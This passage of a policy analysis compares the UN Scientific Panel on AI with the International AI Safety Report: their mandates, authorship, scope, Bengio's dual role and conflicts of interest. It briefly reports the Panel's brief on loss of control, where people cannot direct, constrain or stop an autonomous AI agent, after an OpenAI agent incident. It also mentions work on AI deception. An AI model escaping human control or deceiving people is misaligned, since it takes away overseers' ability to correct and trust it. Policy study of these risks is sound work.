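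None of this means the UK has rejected the UN bodies. A government about to chair the G20 would naturally promote an agreement there, and a smaller group may find it easier to agree. But most members of the G77 and China have no seat of their own at the G20, whereas they do at the Global Dialogue. Burnham did offer the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which is the kind of capacity building the UK had favoured in June.

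The second Global Dialogue falls during the UK's presidency. The UK could propose the Compact's principles there or in the consultations on common understandings, but the Prime Minister's Office has not announced any plan to do so.

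## How does the UN panel relate to the International AI Safety Report?

The Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report are separate, and neither has authority over the other. However, Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel used the Safety Report as a source for its preliminary report of July 2026.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that its mandate came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and that the IPCC inspired it. The UK government commissioned it, and an interim version came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before a summit in India. Bengio's team also issued two short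 updates in October and November 2025. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, these were meant to give decision-makers "timely updates" between editions.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has 220 pages and 1,451 references. More than 30 people wrote it, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of each chapter. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then went to government-nominated advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers decided which comments to accept.

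The UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's membership list of July 2025 names the UN's adviser as Amandeep Gill, the senior UN official who also coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat. The same list includes a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries.

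The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded. IISD describes the edition as commissioned by the UK government, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK therefore very likely pays for much of the work. But the acknowledgements name no funder, and the disclaimer mentions "governments that have supported its development", so other governments may also contribute.

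The two assessments differ in the following ways.

| | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founding authority | Mandate from the Bletchley summit, 2023, and a UK commission | UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Choice of authors | An independent team under the chair; governments nominate advisers, not writers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
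| Size | Over 30 writers; over 100 experts contribute in some way | 40 members |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Benefits and development | Background to the discussion of risks | Main subjects, including health, education, farming and languages |
| Military questions | No chapter on military uses, but chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks | Outside the mandate, though criminal and terrorist misuse is not |
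| Government review | Governments' nominees comment on a draft | None; governments give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year |
| Policy advice | No recommendations | Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive |
| Timing | Yearly so far, before AI summits, with short updates | Yearly, for the Global Dialogue, with thematic briefs |
| Funding | Probably the UK government for the most part | UN staff and voluntary donations |

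Governments are more closely involved with the Safety Report's text than with the Panel's. Some of the people they nominate to comment on it are also serving officials. In July 2025 the UK's nominee was the chief scientific adviser at its technology department, and the EU's worked in the European AI Office. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes the nominees' role as technical feedback only, and they have no veto. Yet the UK asked for more distance between governments and scientists at the UN than there is in its own report. It may have thought that scientists could resist comments from about 30 governments more easily than pressure from 193.

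### The preliminary report

The Panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report has 58 pages and 386 references. Its seven chapters of findings cover AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

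The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its *Preliminary Report* as "first-of-its-kind" on the report's web page. The UK government had already called the Safety Report's January 2025 edition the first comprehensive synthesis of research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. The Panel's claim is fair if it means the first report by a standing UN body, but the *Preliminary Report* was not the first international scientific assessment of AI.

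Much of the preliminary report concerns topics that the Safety Report does not cover. The panel's members describe machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". They also report that AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that patients benefited because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment.

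They also summarise a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved the students' results in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, but those who had relied on it did worse in later testing. A version that gave guided hints raised practice results by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later test results. Findings like these are useful to an education ministry, whereas the Safety Report is more useful to officials who must judge a new model's dangers.

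The two reports are most closely comparable on what both call the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the risk of waiting too long for evidence than on the risk of acting too early. In the summary, its members warn that by the time evidence exists "it might be too late" to make the decisions that depend on it. In the governance chapter, they also mention the opposite risk, deciding now with too little scientific grounding, and cite the Safety Report. But they do not explain what harm a premature rule could do, so a minister who read only the Panel's version would find a stronger case for acting soon.

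The Panel's members add that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Better research would solve only part of the problem for those countries, because they also need the expertise to use it.

The members cite the Safety Report's 2026 edition in seven places. Their reference list includes it twice, as numbers 10 and 21, probably an oversight in a hurried text. They rely on it for, among other things, recent gains in AI capabilities, the point that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and the risks of open models. They cite no sources in their paragraph on losing control of AI agents, even for the claim that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. The Safety Report has an eight-page section on the subject.

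### The question about duplication

At the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June 2026, the UK's representative asked how the Panel would fit in with other processes, define its own subject and avoid repeating others' work, according to the United Nations transcript. The only example the representative named was the Safety Report.

After the last government had spoken, Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, took turns replying for about twelve minutes, mainly on autonomous AI, cyberattacks, languages and child safety. Bengio did not address the UK's point. Ressa addressed it only after the meeting's chair had begun to close the session, when she asked to add one more thing.

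She called the Safety Report "one of the very significant sources of scientific knowledge and consensus" on AI's capabilities and risks, and said Bengio had chaired it. She said it had been an important source for the Panel, whose members "relied upon the synthesis" of impacts and risks, and that governments would see it cited in the preliminary report. She encouraged anyone who had not read it to take a look.

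This was a good answer about using existing work, and the citations support it, but Ressa did not say where the Panel's scope would end. Bengio's team on the International AI Safety Report had already narrowed its subject to emerging risks in the 2026 edition, partly to complement the Panel's work. That edition came out nine days before the General Assembly appointed the Panel. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered.

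The Panel's members have not made a matching concession. In July they planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and possibly on subjects such as space, the courts and financial markets. Most of these fall outside the Safety Report's narrower scope. However, their first brief, published in September, was about loss of control. According to the UN summary, they defined this as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They did not predict a severe case, but they also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

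That overlap was worthwhile because the incident that prompted the brief happened months after the Safety Report's 2026 edition, and governments would otherwise have had to wait for an update or the next edition. The risk is that both teams will respond to the next incident and rely on the same few specialists.

In 2024, the UN's advisory body proposed that the Panel build on the International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned. So far the two are linked mostly through the people they share. Three of the Safety Report's advisers sit on the Panel: Balaraman Ravindran, who is India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are senior advisers. The Panel's members have proposed a UN platform for continuous discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists, which would complement the AI summits, but their published next steps include no formal arrangement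 with the Safety Report. Even a simple agreement to read each other's drafts and decide which team covers an urgent event would answer most of the UK's question.

### Bengio's two roles

Bengio can coordinate the two assessments without any formal agreement. He knows which studies the Safety Report's writers have reviewed and what the Panel plans to publish. He has shown no sign of giving up the Safety Report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that he pledged continued support for independent scientific reporting in a session at the India summit, eight days after his appointment to the Panel.

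But agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups of scientists would be, because one group used the other's synthesis and Bengio helped to lead both. A government that treats the reports as two confirmations is partly counting the same evidence twice. Other UN advice draws on the same sources. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* lists the 2025 Safety Report among its resources, along with a separate paper in which Bengio and others argue that superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks.

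Bengio has less influence over the Panel than over the Safety Report, which reduces the problem. He has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but he co-chairs the Panel with Ressa, and all 40 members can review its text. It also helped that Ressa, not Bengio, vouched for the Safety Report in June, although she may have done so only because she noticed that nobody had answered the UK. The Panel would be in a stronger position if its rules required Bengio to recuse himself whenever members assess a claim that relies on the Safety Report.

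### Is it useful to have both?

Having two assessments certainly duplicates some effort, because both cover AI agents, cyberattacks, biological misuse, testing and open models. It also risks contradictions, though these are harder to find. In February the Safety Report put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and in July the Panel wrote that over a billion people used conversational AI each week. Growth and different definitions probably explain the gap, but readers could mistake it for a disagreement. Each team could prevent this by explaining where its figures differ from the other's.

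The Safety Report is narrower in scope than the Panel's work, but the Panel has been faster. The common defence that a narrow, fast technical report and a broad, universal one meet different needs is therefore only partly right. Planning for the Safety Report's 2026 edition began a year before publication, whereas the Panel's members produced a preliminary report within four months of their first meeting and a brief on a summer incident by September. Working this quickly meant less depth and less checking. The members describe the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. For a technical question that can wait, the Safety Report is therefore the better source at present.

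The UN's version also has a legitimacy that the UK's lacks, which matters to governments that had no part in the Bletchley process. The General Assembly appointed the Panel, and eight of its members come from African countries. Only three African countries nominated advisers to the Safety Report, and almost all of its writers work at institutions in Europe or North America. The Panel's broader membership probably helped its members notice problems such as the Tigrinya translations.

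Legitimacy is different from accuracy, however, and depends on who is judging. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in the Panel, yet the Safety Report gives its participating governments more opportunity to comment on the text. The UN has a wider membership, but the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, voted against the Panel. It is also missing from the Safety Report's latest list of nominating countries, while China has experts on both the Panel and the Safety Report.

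The remaining objection is that 40 people from different countries and disciplines can agree only on weak findings. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a version of this argument about the Panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which does not mention the people who design and train them. Salvaggio sees this as an attempt at neutrality that hides human responsibility and could lead policymakers to overlook it too.

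The criticism applies more to the definition than to the report as a whole. Elsewhere, the members write that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable". They also warn of catastrophic outcomes, so consensus did not prevent strong findings.

The members appear cautious when describing particular countries. In a passage on elections, they mention faked calls in the voice of a sitting head of state without naming the person or the country, and they identify Romania, where a court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. Ordinary UN diplomacy may explain this caution just as well as the need for consensus does. Under the disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, which makes strong wording easier to agree on, but readers can't tell how many members support any given sentence.

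### Conflicts of interest

On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, the British news site Byline Times challenged the Panel's independence from the AI industry. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it assessed.

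An acknowledged conflict may not have changed any finding, and the Panel's published work does not look lenient. Its members wrote in July that developers' safety thresholds lacked external verification, and in September they concluded that OpenAI's incident exposed neglected security practices and deeper problems with how companies train agents. But funders could also influence which subjects a panel studies, and readers would find that much harder to detect.

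At the June briefing, Pakistan had already asked for safeguards because large technology companies have such a big role in AI research, and Uganda had supported the Panel's work on managing disclosures. Members have promised, as UN experts, not to accept instructions from any government or other source, but that promise does not cover financial ties. The General Assembly did not require members' disclosures to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether a member with such a tie worked on the relevant chapter.

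The Safety Report has a similar problem, since AI companies comment on its drafts and the government that commissioned it also wants to attract AI investment. The report at least names the companies that reviewed it.
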